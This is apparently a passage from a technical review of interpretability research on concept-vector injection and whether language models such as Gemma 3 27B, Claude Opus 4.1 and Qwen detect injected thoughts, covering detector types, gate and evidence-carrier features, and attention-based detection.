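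All of these designs can fail if the concept vector v also changes the expectation, which is possible because nothing confines v to the directions that hold present content. The neuron's input then changes by α(w · v − u · v), so an injection that raises the present content and the expectation equally has no effect on the neuron at any strength. In the example, injecting (0, 3, 3) instead of (0, 3, 0) at a strength of 2 turns the control state (5, 0, 1) into (5, 6, 7), which is normal in a conversation about baking. This may be a practical problem, because researchers record concept vectors just after the model has read "Tell me about bread", when its expectation of bread should be high.

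### Three kinds of detector

People use "anomaly detection" for at least three different computations.

A size detector responds to the length of the residual stream, whatever its direction. Such a detector is harder to build in models such as Gemma, which rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each MLP. The MLP can therefore detect a long injection only indirectly. For example, if the injection doubles the length of the vector, the rescaling halves everything that was there before.

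A direction detector responds when the residual stream has a large value along a direction where ordinary text rarely produces one. Its baseline for normal values is fixed, as in the formula with a constant μ.

A mismatch detector compares the content with an expectation computed from the conversation at hand, as in the formula with w and u.

Three kinds of test vector can help to tell these detectors apart.

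| | Random vector as long as a concept vector | Negated concept vector | Concept that fits the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size detector | Reported as often as the concept vector | Reported about as often | Reported as usual |
| Direction detector | Reported only if it falls on covered directions | Reported if both signs are covered | Reported, with false positives when the text alone raises the concept |
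| Mismatch detector | Reported only if it falls on covered directions | Reported if too little counts as well as too much | No false positives from the text alone, and possibly fewer reports |

Injecting random vectors can rule out a size detector but does little to distinguish the other two. A random vector in a space with 5,376 dimensions has almost no overlap with any particular direction, so both would miss it unless they covered nearly all directions.

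In the simple version above, a mismatch detector still detects bread injected into a conversation about baking. The injection raises the content from 6 to 12 while the expectation stays at 7, so the neuron computes 12 − 7 − 2 = 3, just as it did in the neutral conversation. The detector becomes less sensitive only if its tolerance widens where the content naturally varies more. With a tolerance of 6, for instance, it would miss the same injection. A more reliable way to tell a mismatch detector from a direction detector is to compare how they respond to a conversation that is really about bread, with nothing injected.

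### Random and negated vectors

Lindsey's results with random vectors are hard to reconcile with a size detector in Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported random vectors only at a length corresponding to a strength of 8, four times the strength at which it had a 20% success rate with concept vectors. Even then, it reported them in only 9 of 100 trials (95% confidence interval about 4% to 16%). The comparison also favors random vectors, because they have no correct name and so every detection counts, whereas the 20% for concept vectors excludes trials in which the model named the wrong concept.

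Negated concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, although they have no obvious meaning. The vector for bread, for example, is the activation for "bread" minus an average over many other words, and its negative doesn't represent any particular concept. When the model reported random or negated vectors, it named things such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", which Lindsey suspects it made up.

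The vector's axis therefore matters much more than its sign. A detector would behave this way if it had neurons for both signs of the directions that concept vectors lie along. Another possible explanation is that later layers respond only weakly to random directions, so a random vector of the same length disturbs less of the later computation. The model might then be detecting the disturbance rather than the vector. Lindsey's tests cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

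Results from Gemma 3 27B hint at what the covered directions are. Macar and colleagues interpret the three further directions that triggered reports from both ends as contrasts between casual and formal language, between concrete and abstract things, and between emotions and careers. The concrete end of the second contrast includes eagles and falcons, and the abstract end includes frustration and probability. If the normal state for the prompt lies somewhere in between, a large shift towards either end would count as a deviation. In the ten-position task of Zou and colleagues, random vectors also failed where concept vectors of the same length succeeded.

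None of this shows whether what counts as "normal" is fixed or depends on the conversation. Lindsey and Macar et al. asked their detection questions in conversations about interpretability research, where most of the injected concepts would be out of place.

### Why the model always reports some concepts and never others

When the injection layer and strength are fixed, Gemma's detection rate ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the concept. Macar and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts. The average rate was 38.2%, but 55 concepts reached at least 90% and Gemma never detected 63 others. Chance can't explain this spread, because if every concept had a true rate of 38.2%, the probability of missing a given concept in all 100 trials would be about 1 in 10²¹. The concepts also ranked much the same when the researchers changed the trial number in the prompt.

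Vector length does not explain why "garlic" has a detection rate of 100% and "silk" 0%. In their Appendix H, Macar and colleagues report that longer concept vectors were detected slightly less often (ρ = −0.151, where ρ is a rank correlation between −1 and 1). After they controlled for the direction that separates detected from undetected concepts, the correlation became weakly positive (0.161). The lengths vary by only about 21% around their average, so this test does not show that length is irrelevant. Injection strength, which multiplies the length, clearly matters.

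Another possibility is that the model detects vectors that translate easily into words. The model's final matrix, called the unembedding matrix, has a vector for every token. Macar and colleagues measured how strongly each concept vector promotes its own name through this matrix. The correlation with detection was moderate (ρ = 0.367), well below the 0.607 for the separating direction. How strongly a vector promoted any token at all, whether or not it was the concept's name, was nearly unrelated to detection (0.087). They also rotated the vectors of undetected concepts towards the nearest token vectors. The detection rate did not rise, as would be expected if ease of translation were not decisive.

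Zou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about size by comparing concepts that three smaller models localize well with concepts they localize poorly. In the attention heads they studied, the injection's main change to the keys was 8% to 22% larger for the well-localized concepts, while the heads' queries responded to this change 20% to 80% more strongly. How well a component lines up with a change therefore seems to matter more than how large the change is.

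A detector that covers only some directions would produce such differences. Lindsey concludes that Claude has this kind of detector, because it misses some concepts at strengths that are enough for it to detect others. A mismatch detector could also produce the differences, because some concepts fit a conversation about a model's mind better than others. Gemma never detected "irony" or "mirrors", although both often came up in its denials. When "mirrors" was injected, it denied having an injected thought and added that it had been considering "the inherent limitations of self-perception". Macar and colleagues suggest that the model treats such a concept as a natural continuation of its reasoning.

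The direction that separates detected from undetected concepts also supports this explanation. When Macar and colleagues projected ordinary prompts onto it, prompts about concrete objects, science and coding scored high, while abstract concepts, self-correction and questions about the identity of language models scored low. A prompt that asks a model about its own thoughts would probably score low too, so high-scoring concepts would contrast with it most.

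But Gemma also never detected "pillows" or "silk", which have nothing to do with self-perception. And Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", although Lindsey's prompt was almost the same as the one given to Gemma. Lindsey also required the model to name the concept correctly, so abstract nouns may have scored higher partly because they are easier to name. Even so, how well a concept fits the conversation can't fully explain the results in both models. More likely, the two models are sensitive to different directions.

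Macar and colleagues tested more directly for a signal of abnormality. They steered Gemma on unrelated prompts with the direction that separates detected from undetected concepts at layer 37, where they inject. Its replies became more assertive and enthusiastic but expressed no more surprise. When they repeated this with the difference between the two groups at layer 45, after seven further layers had processed the injection, the replies also expressed markedly more surprise. They conclude that the later layers add a signal of anomaly or novelty that the concept vectors lack.

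An anomaly detector between these layers would produce this result, but by layer 45 the residual stream may simply contain preparation for an excited reply. Gemma's successful reports tend to be exclamations, such as one about chocolate that begins "Oh... oh wow." The features that researchers have found in these layers, called evidence carriers and gate features, show in more detail what happens there.

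### Would an anomaly detector count as introspection?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel accept that some models detect injections but argue that this does not amount to introspection. They point out that in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials. A high score therefore cannot show which one the model is tracking.

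They require two things of introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input, which injection guarantees. It must also come from a second-order representation, one that is about another representation. Taking a hidden state as input is not enough, because every layer of a transformer does that. They compare second-order representation to reflection in programming languages, which lets a program obtain descriptions of its own values as well as use them.

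The main example is a size detector. Suppose injection lengthens a hidden state, and a feature that responds to length then directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The reports would be reliable and would depend on the internal state, but the mechanism would be the same in kind as any other feature that triggers a response, and it would not represent the hidden state as a hidden state.

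To separate the two statements, they added trials that change only the text. Before the prompt's usual explanation of the experiment, they told the model about twenty times that it was obsessed with a concept and had to talk about it. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injected thought and no injected thought, it reported an injection in none of the control trials, 10.9% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of trials with the manipulated text. They also gave models a third option, prompt manipulation, and found that the models did not reliably tell the two interventions apart. They conclude that the reports are consistent with sensitivity to anything irregular.

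The 48.5% rate is ambiguous. The text includes an instruction to mention the concept in every response, and with only two options to choose from, claiming an injection is the obvious way to comply. The model may be following instructions without detecting anything. If a detector is responsible, it is probably not a mismatch detector, because twenty sentences about a concept make that concept expected. The low rate for real injections is probably due to the settings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel injected at layer 8, whereas Macar and colleagues got their best results at layer 37.

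The results with three options are less uniform than the conclusion suggests. In one version of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B chose "thought injection" on 40.2% of injected trials, 17.3% of trials with manipulated text and 11.7% of controls, so it was sensitive to the difference. But it also chose "prompt manipulation" on 37.6% of injected trials. In the main version, the model performed near chance, but the injection was at layer 2. At such an early layer, an injected vector may act much like a changed word in the prompt, which would make the two interventions hard for any mechanism to distinguish.

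There is independent evidence that text alone can set off a report. Macar and colleagues found no false positives with trial numbers from 1 to 10, but some other numbers systematically led Gemma to report false detections. For example, "Trial 30" reliably produced a report about apples.

Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection. They adopt Lindsey's four criteria, under which detecting a change inside the model counts as introspective access as long as the report depends on the change, the influence stays internal, and the answer is not a direct translation of the change. They designed their task to meet these conditions by keeping the text identical and scoring only the first output token. When they put the concept words in the prompt instead of injecting the concepts, the models rarely identified the right position, so an odd word does not have the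 same effect as an altered internal state.

That control addresses the worry about text for their task, but not the argument about second-order representation. A length threshold could probably satisfy Zou and colleagues' conditions, because the model would register that something is too long before turning this into a "Yes", but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel would still reject it. They also say that a model could pass their own three-option test without second-order representations, and that a real monitor might represent a state correctly without knowing where it came from. They do not attribute the strong notion of introspection to Lindsey, who defines introspection in terms of function.

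A mismatch detector comes closer to their standard than a length threshold does, since its output depends on how one representation compares with another. As evidence of more than a comparison, they would want the same signal to appear for different kinds of abnormality, and later computation to use it as information about the model's own processing, for instance to express less confidence. They also ask for tests that separate what the signal supposedly represents from its usual cue. A length detector would be tested on long states without an intervention and on interventions that leave the length unchanged. The equivalent tests for a mismatch detector would use surprising text without an injection and injected concepts that the conversation already makes likely.

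## The circuit of evidence carriers and gates in Gemma 3 27B

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues traced what happens inside Gemma 3 27B between the injection and the answer. They used the same 500 concepts as in their other tests and injected them at layer 37 with a strength of 4, the setting at which the model most often both reported an injection and named the right concept. They then looked for the layers that matter for detection and the individual MLP features that account for it.

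### The search by layer

To test which MLPs' responses to the injected vector matter for detection, Macar and colleagues took each layer after the injection in turn and replaced its MLP's output with the average from runs without injection. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output had the largest effect, cutting the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. They also did the reverse, copying each component's output from injected runs into runs without injection, and only the layer-45 MLP clearly raised detection by itself. This MLP also mattered most when they injected at layer 29, so its importance does not depend on its distance from the injection.

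The fall from 39.0% to 24.2% is a loss of about 38% of the detections. Most detections remain, so the rest of the network must also contribute or be able to compensate.

Replacing the output of a whole attention layer had little effect on detection. Macar and colleagues also examined the 50 attention heads that a gradient-based score ranked as most influential. For each head, they trained two simple classifiers to separate detected from undetected concepts, one on the residual stream just before the head adds its output and one on the residual stream just after. Adding the head's output lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points. They therefore concentrated on the MLPs.

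### Editing one feature at a time

The researchers divided the MLPs into smaller parts using transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of interpretability tools for Gemma 3. Each transcoder approximates one MLP with about 262,000 features. The 24 transcoders for layers 38 to 61 therefore contain about 6.3 million features that could take part in detection.

Every feature has an activation, which is a number, and an output vector of length 1, which it adds to the MLP's output in proportion to its activation. To change a feature from its current activation F to a target value T, Macar and colleagues add a correction to the real MLP's output:

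correction = (T − F) × output vector

If a feature has an activation of 2 and the target is 10, they add 8 times its output vector. Gemma rescales vectors before and after each MLP, which the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls pre-norm and post-norm. They add this correction after the second rescaling, just before the MLP's output joins the residual stream, and only at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

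This method leaves the original MLP in place, so whatever the transcoder doesn't reproduce stays in the model, and only the chosen feature's contribution changes.

### Gate features

Macar and colleagues first looked for features that push the answer directly toward "Yes" or "No". With u for a token's vector in the model's final matrix, they scored each feature as follows:

score = [output vector · (u_Yes − u_No)] × activation

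A negative score means the feature promotes "No". For example, if the product in brackets is −0.5 and the activation is 10, the score is −5. The formula measures only the feature's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later layers. The 200 features with the most negative scores became the candidate gate features.

The top feature in this ranking is L45 F9959 (feature 9959 in layer 45). In ordinary text, it is active just before or during an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO", and where the answer to a question begins with "No". Another gate, L50 F167, responds to phrases such as "look no further" and "to no avail". None of these examples involve injections or unusual internal states.

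The gate L45 F9959 is most active when nothing is injected. Adding or subtracting a concept vector lowers its activation, so a plot of activation against injection strength looks like an upside-down V. Its activation has a correlation of −0.851 with the size of the injection, regardless of sign, but only −0.228 with detection, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. This one feature is therefore much better at indicating how strong an injection is than whether the model will report it, which it indicates poorly. The two other gates that Macar and colleagues describe in detail have the same inverted V and similarly modest correlations with detection, −0.326 and −0.271.

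Macar and colleagues then "ablated" the gates by restoring their values from a run without injection. These values are high, so ablating the gates in an injected run switches them back on. Since the gates promote "No", the model returns to its usual "No" and reports far fewer injections. Removing the gates should instead lead to more reports.

They did this for 100 randomly chosen concepts with ten trials each. Restoring the top gates reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, so fewer than 200 features out of several million were needed for about three quarters of the detections. In the opposite experiment, they set the gates to the low values found in injected runs, without injecting anything. The model then reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. It otherwise had no false positives, so lowering the gates is sometimes enough to produce a report.

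Macar and colleagues repeated both experiments with the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes". Neither restoring these features nor copying their values from injected runs measurably affected detection. Injection therefore seems to change the answer mainly by weakening the support for "No". The comparison also shows that a group of features can have a strong direct connection to the answer without being important for detection.

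The result for the gates partly reflects how they were selected. Macar and colleagues chose features that promote the answer "No", so raising their activation will make "No" more likely. But the selection did not guarantee that injection would lower these features so much that restoring them cancels most detections. This finding explains only the last part of the process, not why injection lowers the gates' activation.

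### Evidence carriers

A single transcoder feature cannot produce an inverted V by reading the injected vector directly. Adding the vector and subtracting it shift the feature's input in opposite directions, so only one of them can have the required effect, as with a single "yes" direction. An earlier component has to transform the injection.

Macar and colleagues therefore looked for earlier features that each respond to one direction and reduce the activity of the gates. They call them weak evidence carriers and selected them by four criteria:

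- The feature's activation increases with injection strength.
- Its activation has a nonzero correlation with detection.
- Its activation has a nonzero correlation with forced identification (naming the concept after a scripted affirmation).
- Its output vector has a negative product with the input weights of the top gates, so that the feature suppresses them.

As stated, the second and third criteria exclude very few features, since almost any measured correlation differs from zero. Hundreds of thousands of features qualified. These features are most common in layer 38, right after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

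Some of the top carriers are specific to a concept. A feature for geological terms responds to the vector for "granite", and one for astronomical phenomena responds to "constellations". Others respond to many concepts. One feature for interjections and informal transitions is among the top carriers for bread, trees, monuments and constellations.

Two carriers are enough to show how such features could produce an inverted V. Suppose that one responds when the experimenter adds the concept vector and the other when the experimenter subtracts it:

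c₊ = ReLU(α)

c₋ = ReLU(−α)

The gate has an activation of 10 without injection and loses 2 for each unit of either carrier:

gate = ReLU(10 − 2c₊ − 2c₋)

Finally, suppose the rest of the model contributes 5 toward "Yes" and the gate contributes its activation toward "No", so the logit difference Δ is 5 minus the gate's activation.

| Injection strength α | c₊ | c₋ | Gate | Δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
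| −4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | −1 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −5 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | −1 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

Each carrier rises in only one direction, but both reduce the gate, so the gate peaks at zero strength. With c₊ alone, the gate would stay at 10 for every negative strength. This is the same as the design with one neuron per direction, except that the neurons' activity reduces "No" instead of increasing "Yes".

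The example also reproduces the effects of the interventions. At a strength of 4, restoring the gate from 2 to 10 changes Δ from 3 to −5, so the answer becomes "No". Setting the gate to 2 in a run without injection produces a "Yes". Restoring c₊ to 0 in the injected run returns the gate to 10, which also changes the answer to "No". If another concept vector overlaps half as much with the carrier's preferred direction, then at a strength of 4, c₊ is 2 and the gate falls only to 6, so the model answers "No" even though part of the circuit has responded to the injection.

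Macar and colleagues tested the connection between carriers and gates on six concepts, again by restoring features to the values they have without injection. At a strength of 4, restoring all the carriers roughly doubled the activation of L45 F9959, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Restoring only the top 5% of carriers also raised it substantially, while restoring features weakly connected to the gate made almost no difference. Two other gates showed the same pattern.

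The carriers suppressed the gate both for "trees", which the model detects in 97% of trials, and for "monuments", which it never detects. The suppression was weaker for concepts with low detection rates, and Macar and colleagues conclude that detection fails when the gates are not suppressed enough. This is plausible, but L45 F9959 correlates only weakly with detection, so insufficient suppression of this one gate can explain only a small part of the differences between concepts.

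This result is also less surprising because the selection criteria admit only features that grow with injection and have a negative connection to the gates, so restoring those features should raise the gates. The experiment confirms that the connection has this effect in the real model, where other paths could have cancelled it. It doesn't show that Gemma has a separate system for collecting evidence of injections.

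Features that respond to an injection are easy to find whether or not a model has a detector. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences and trained a linear classifier to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the classifier was right in 37.2% of trials before the model had been trained, compared with 11% for guessing. Rubin and colleagues note that this task differs from yes-or-no detection. Still, if a network with random weights carries traces of an injection to the position of the answer, finding many responsive features in Gemma is weak evidence for a detector. Changing the features and observing the answer provides stronger evidence.

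### What the carriers leave unexplained

Macar and colleagues made the same interventions on carriers as on gates. The unedited detection rates differ slightly between the two experiments.

| | Gates (up to 200) | Evidence carriers (about 441,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with injection | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| Detection after restoring the features | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Detection without injection, with the features set to their injected values | up to 25.1% | about 10.5% |
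| Forced identification with injection | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Forced identification after restoring the features | 46.2% | 38.3% |

Restoring all the carriers reduces detection almost as much as restoring the gates, but it takes about 441,000 features, or 7% of the total in these layers. The effect grows gradually as more features return to their normal values. No small group is essential, which suggests that many carriers provide overlapping information.

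Something other than the carriers probably helps to lower the gates in a real injection. When Macar and colleagues gave all the carriers their injected values without an injection, the detection rate reached only about 10.5%, compared with 25.1% when they set the gates directly. If the carriers caused the whole fall in the gates, giving them their injected values should lower the gates as much as an injection does, and the detection rate should be at least as high as when the gates are set directly.

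The rescaling before each MLP is one candidate explanation, because it can produce an inverted V without any carriers. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 20 and a component of 10 along the direction that activates a gate, which is 0.5 of the total length. Adding an injected vector that also has a length of 20 and lies at a right angle to the residual stream increases the total length to about 28.3. The component is still 10, but it is now only 0.35 of the total, so the gate receives a weaker input after rescaling. Subtracting the vector has the same effect.

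Rescaling can't be the whole explanation for L45 F9959, because the gate's activation doubled when Macar and colleagues restored the carriers while the injected vector remained in the residual stream. Random vectors also lengthen the residual stream, yet they rarely lead to reports in Claude Opus 4.1. But any contribution from rescaling would be absent when researchers set the carriers to their injected values without an injection, which is consistent with the shortfall. Attention could also contribute, as could features that the four criteria missed.

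Restoring the carriers cuts forced identification by about a third, whereas restoring the gates cuts it by a fifth. This makes sense if the carriers include representations of the concept itself, while the gates mostly reflect that something has activated the carriers. With the gates restored, the model usually denies an injection, but it still names the concept in nearly half of the trials where its reply already begins with an affirmation.

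### The graph for "Bread"

An attribution graph shows features as nodes and their influence on each other as lines. Macar and colleagues drew such graphs with steering attribution, a method that combines how much a feature changes with injection strength and how much that change affects the answer. Larger nodes and thicker lines indicate larger contributions to the total effect. The graph for "bread", a concept Gemma detects in 91% of trials, shows the proposed route from the injected vector to the answer.

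The route begins in the residual stream at layer 37, where the injection activates two features related to the concept, one of which responds to food preferences and descriptions of meals. It also activates two others that don't depend on the concept. All four features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that divides the residual stream into features, much as a transcoder divides the computation of an MLP.

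These features connect to evidence carriers in the following layers, and the carriers connect to L45 F9959, the most important gate in the graph. As the carriers become more active, this gate becomes less active and contributes less to "No", so the model becomes more likely to report an injection.

The graph suggests how a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept. The injected concepts "bread" and "granite" may activate different features at first, but they suppress many of the same gates. By the time the signal reaches a gate, most of the information about the concept is gone. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that open models often detect an injection and then name the wrong thing. When they replaced the scripted "Ok." with a concept word, the word helped identification much more than detection, as one would expect if the two depend on largely separate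 processes.

A second graph for "bread" contains a more detailed chain. The food feature at layer 37 influences a feature at layer 39 for the subject of a clause about a state or condition, which connects to a feature at layer 41 for the boundary between a question and its answer. After several more steps, the chain reaches a feature at layer 60 normally active just before an affirmative reply. However, Macar and colleagues drew this graph while a trained bias vector was also altering the model, and L45 F9959 plays little part in it. The chain shows how information about food can lead to a "Yes", but the unmodified model may use a different route.

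Macar and colleagues regard the importance of L45 F9959 in the first graph as independent confirmation of its role. The calculation differs from their ablation experiments, but both rely on the same transcoder, so an error in how it defines the feature would affect both. The detailed version of the graph also uses a strength of 6.1 instead of 4 and leaves out features and connections below a chosen threshold. Their totals by layer cover more concepts and are better evidence that the pattern extends beyond bread. Layer 45 contributed the most consistently of any MLP layer, and layer 38 contributed for several concepts.

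### A comparison or a default answer

Macar and colleagues call the carriers and gates together a nonlinear anomaly detection mechanism. The experiments clearly show a nonlinear response. There is much weaker evidence that the circuit compares anything with an expectation, as Lindsey's proposed mechanism would.

A carrier has fixed input weights and a fixed threshold, so it has the same weakness as any detector with a fixed baseline. The carrier for geological terms should also be active in an ordinary conversation about rocks, and would then reduce the gate's activation without an injection. To compare the content with what is expected in context, the model would need other features that raise the gate's activation again when the content is expected.

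Macar and colleagues found features that raise the gate L45 F9959, and resetting those features to the values they have without injection lowers it. But the researchers do not show that these features represent expected content. The features could equally belong to the process that makes "No" the normal answer to this question.

The inverted V peaks at zero injection, as it would if the circuit measured distance from the expected state, but it can't settle whether the circuit does so. Macar and colleagues measured it with a prompt to which the model normally answers "No", so zero injection is also the state in which the prompt gives the gate its usual support. Any disturbance that interferes with this support, or that activates enough carriers, will reduce the gate's activation. If the circuit tracked expectations, the peak should move when the conversation is about the injected concept,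 because some amount of that concept would then be normal.

A simpler description fits the experiments. Gemma answers "No" unless enough features in certain directions become active to overcome the support for "No". Because the directions matter, this is more selective than a general response to disturbance. It also involves more than a single "yes" direction, an explanation already made unlikely by the exchanges between concept vectors and the injections in opposite directions. But in this description the circuit's baseline is fixed, and context matters mainly by setting how firmly the model says "No" to begin with.

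If the gate L45 F9959 supports emphatic "no" answers in general, suppressing it should also weaken a "No" to an unrelated question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The circuit could then produce the general push toward "yes" that Hahami and colleagues found in a smaller model. A model may still answer the underwater question correctly because its factual knowledge also supports "No", while its denial of injected thoughts may rest largely on habit. That would explain why large models mostly keep their answers to factual questions under injection but become more likely to affirm strange claims about themselves. Measuring the gate's activity on control questions, with and without an injection, would test this explanation.

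Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel use a length threshold as their example of detection without introspection. The circuit in Gemma is more complicated because it depends on direction and adds up many signals, but those signals include ordinary representations of things like rocks and food. The experiments don't show any feature that represents the rock representation as abnormal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites the work of Macar and colleagues as a first step toward the mechanistic evidence it asks for, which seems fair. The best hint of something more is the surprise Gemma expressed when Macar and colleagues steered it with a direction taken from layer 45.

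### Transcoders, the judge and one model

Zou and colleagues criticise the study for relying on transcoders, on a language model as judge, and on components chosen because their attribution scores pass a threshold. A transcoder's features may not correspond to the units in which Gemma computes. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that transcoders damaged a small Gemma 2 model's predictions more than sparse autoencoders for MLP outputs did, with the same number of active features. This result may not hold for the successor collection used in the study, Gemma Scope 2.

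The editing method reduces this problem without removing it. Macar and colleagues correct the output of the real MLP, so the gates' effect on detection, a fall from 39.5% to 10.1%, occurs in Gemma itself and does not require the transcoder to be a perfect copy. However, the division into gates and carriers does depend on the transcoder. A different one might split L45 F9959 into several features or combine some of the 441,000 carriers. The number of carriers therefore depends partly on the transcoder used, as Shabalin and Piotrowski's findings about unstable transcoder features would suggest.

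The feature descriptions are also tentative. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them after reading the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly, and a feature may do something different when it is only moderately active. A label such as "tokens preceding emphatic 'no' responses" is a useful guide to a gate, but the interventions are better evidence of its function.

GPT-4.1-mini, another language model, classified which replies counted as detections. It was instructed to accept claims of noticing something unusual and to reject incoherent replies. An edit that damages Gemma's ability to write could therefore lower the detection rate without affecting the detection mechanism. This is unlikely to explain the main results, since Gemma still named the injected concept in 46.2% of forced trials after Macar and colleagues restored the gates, and the same judge would have rejected gibberish there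 too. Errors that affect only borderline claims would be harder to notice.

Macar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what attention does in the circuit. They ablated one attention layer at a time, so if several layers carry the same information, the remaining ones could compensate for the one removed. Their classifiers compare detected with undetected concepts, so they would miss a head that transmits every injection equally well, whether or not the model reports it.

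There is some evidence of such a signal. As injection strength increases, the last position of the prompt attends more to the injected positions and less to the marker at the beginning of the text. This happens for both the 20 concepts that Gemma detects most often and the 20 it detects least often. The steering attributions also show large contributions from attention at layers 39 and 61 for some concepts. If the injection includes the answer position, as in Lindsey's design, the MLPs there can respond to it directly, which may make attention look less important than it would if the injection were confined to earlier positions.

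Attention heads can also respond to both positive and negative injections. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes heads that attend more to the altered token under either kind of injection, in models fine-tuned to report on their activations. Plotted against injection strength, their attention forms a U, the reverse of the gates' inverted V. The fine-tuning may have produced these heads, so they do not show that Gemma has similar ones.

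Macar and colleagues traced the circuit in only one model, Gemma 3 27B. They chose it because it did best on the task among open models of similar size and because transcoders were available for it. They also tested different prompts on Qwen3-235B and different stages of training on OLMo-3.1-32B, but did not trace a circuit in either. The gate pattern is much weaker in the Gemma base model, before post-training. In three smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B, Zou and colleagues found components with a comparable effect on reporting. They call these components gate heads, but they are attention heads, not the gate features of Gemma 3 27B.

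## Attention that reads the altered state from other positions

Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered for detection in Gemma 3 27B. But attention must matter if researchers alter only positions before the answer, because only attention can carry the change to the answer.

### What a head can read

At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream as it stands at the start of the head's own layer. The current position's query, multiplied by the key of each position up to and including the current one, gives that position a score. With d for the number of entries in these vectors:

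score = (query · key) / √d

The head converts the scores into weights, which are proportional to e^score and add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values.

A head in layer 45 reads every position as it stands at the start of layer 45. It can read what the residual stream contained at layer 20 only to the extent that the layers in between have left that content in the running sum. Heads in layer 20 can read it, but what they retrieve has to remain at the current position for another 25 layers before it can be combined with anything from layer 45.

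Suppose an experimenter injects a vector into one position at the output of layer 37. At later positions, attention heads up to layer 37 still read that position's normal state, while heads from layer 38 onwards read its altered state. The model could collect both states at a later position and compare them, though no one has shown that a model does this. It could also compare the altered state with the positions before the injection, which stay unchanged in every layer.

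The attention weights also depend on differences between positions. Suppose a head gives each of three positions a score of 0, so each has a weight of one third. If an injection raises one score to 2, that position's weight rises to 79% and the other two fall to 11% each. If the injection raises all three scores by 2, the weights don't change, although the head still brings over altered values. In Lindsey's design, the altered positions can gain weight while the unaltered explanation before "Trial 1" loses it.

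### Detecting an injection that has already ended

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether a model can detect an injection that is no longer active when it answers. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model specialised for programming. While the model processed a first message and a scripted reply, they injected a vector for one of nine concepts, such as cats, bread or death, into layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector and asked in a second message whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. They started the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word.

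Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In this experiment, the stored keys and values were the only trace of the injection. The text was the same in both conditions, and the second message and the answer position never received the vector.

With the basic prompt, the injection hardly changed the probability of a "yes" answer, which was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explains how attention makes earlier activations available at later positions and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

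The document seems to change how much the stored traces influence the answer, as well as making the model more likely to say "yes" in general. If it did only the latter, the injection would shift the log-odds of "yes" by the same amount with or without the document. A rough calculation from the average probabilities instead gives a shift of about 0.4 without the document and about 4.4 with it.

The reason the document helps is less clear. Texts of similar length about gardening or the history of psychology helped much less, even with the same description of the experiment. But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues described the intervention vaguely and asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model did well without any document. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy with and without an injection, was 68%, and rose to 84% when they added meaningless Latin filler.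 A model could answer this vague question correctly just because the concept is prominent, without detecting that anyone had intervened. Falsely telling the model that they had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as describing the intervention accurately, so the reports don't show that the model can identify the kind of intervention.

The document also had different effects in larger models. With it, balanced accuracy was 88.6% in Qwen2.5-72B, where several other documents worked as well. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had none.

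Control questions limit how much of the effect a general push toward "yes" can explain. In the 32-billion-parameter model, injection moved the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they moved more than answers to the detection question. With the informative document, answers to the detection question moved by 39.1 points. Across 16 prompts, the concept vectors raised "yes" answers by an average of 21.1 points, while random noise of the same length raised them by 0.24 points.

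The logit lens first shows an effect of the injection at around layer 48. The effect is largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approaches 100%, and drops sharply in the last two or three layers. The paper calls the layers where the effect appears middle layers, although they are in the last quarter of the network. The same pattern appears with prompts to which the model finally answers "no", so a denial does not mean that the stored traces had no influence. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar rise and fall in two larger models. The logit lens detects only information that the final matrix can convert into words, so other traces of the injection may be present before layer 48.

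Attention also brought over information about which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between trials so that the injected vector could not simply promote the right digit. They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the injected concept. It is 0 bits if the choice reveals nothing and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the model is always right. At layer 62, it was 0.61 bits with the basic prompt and 1.05 bits with the informative document. The highest value with any prompt was 1.66 bits.

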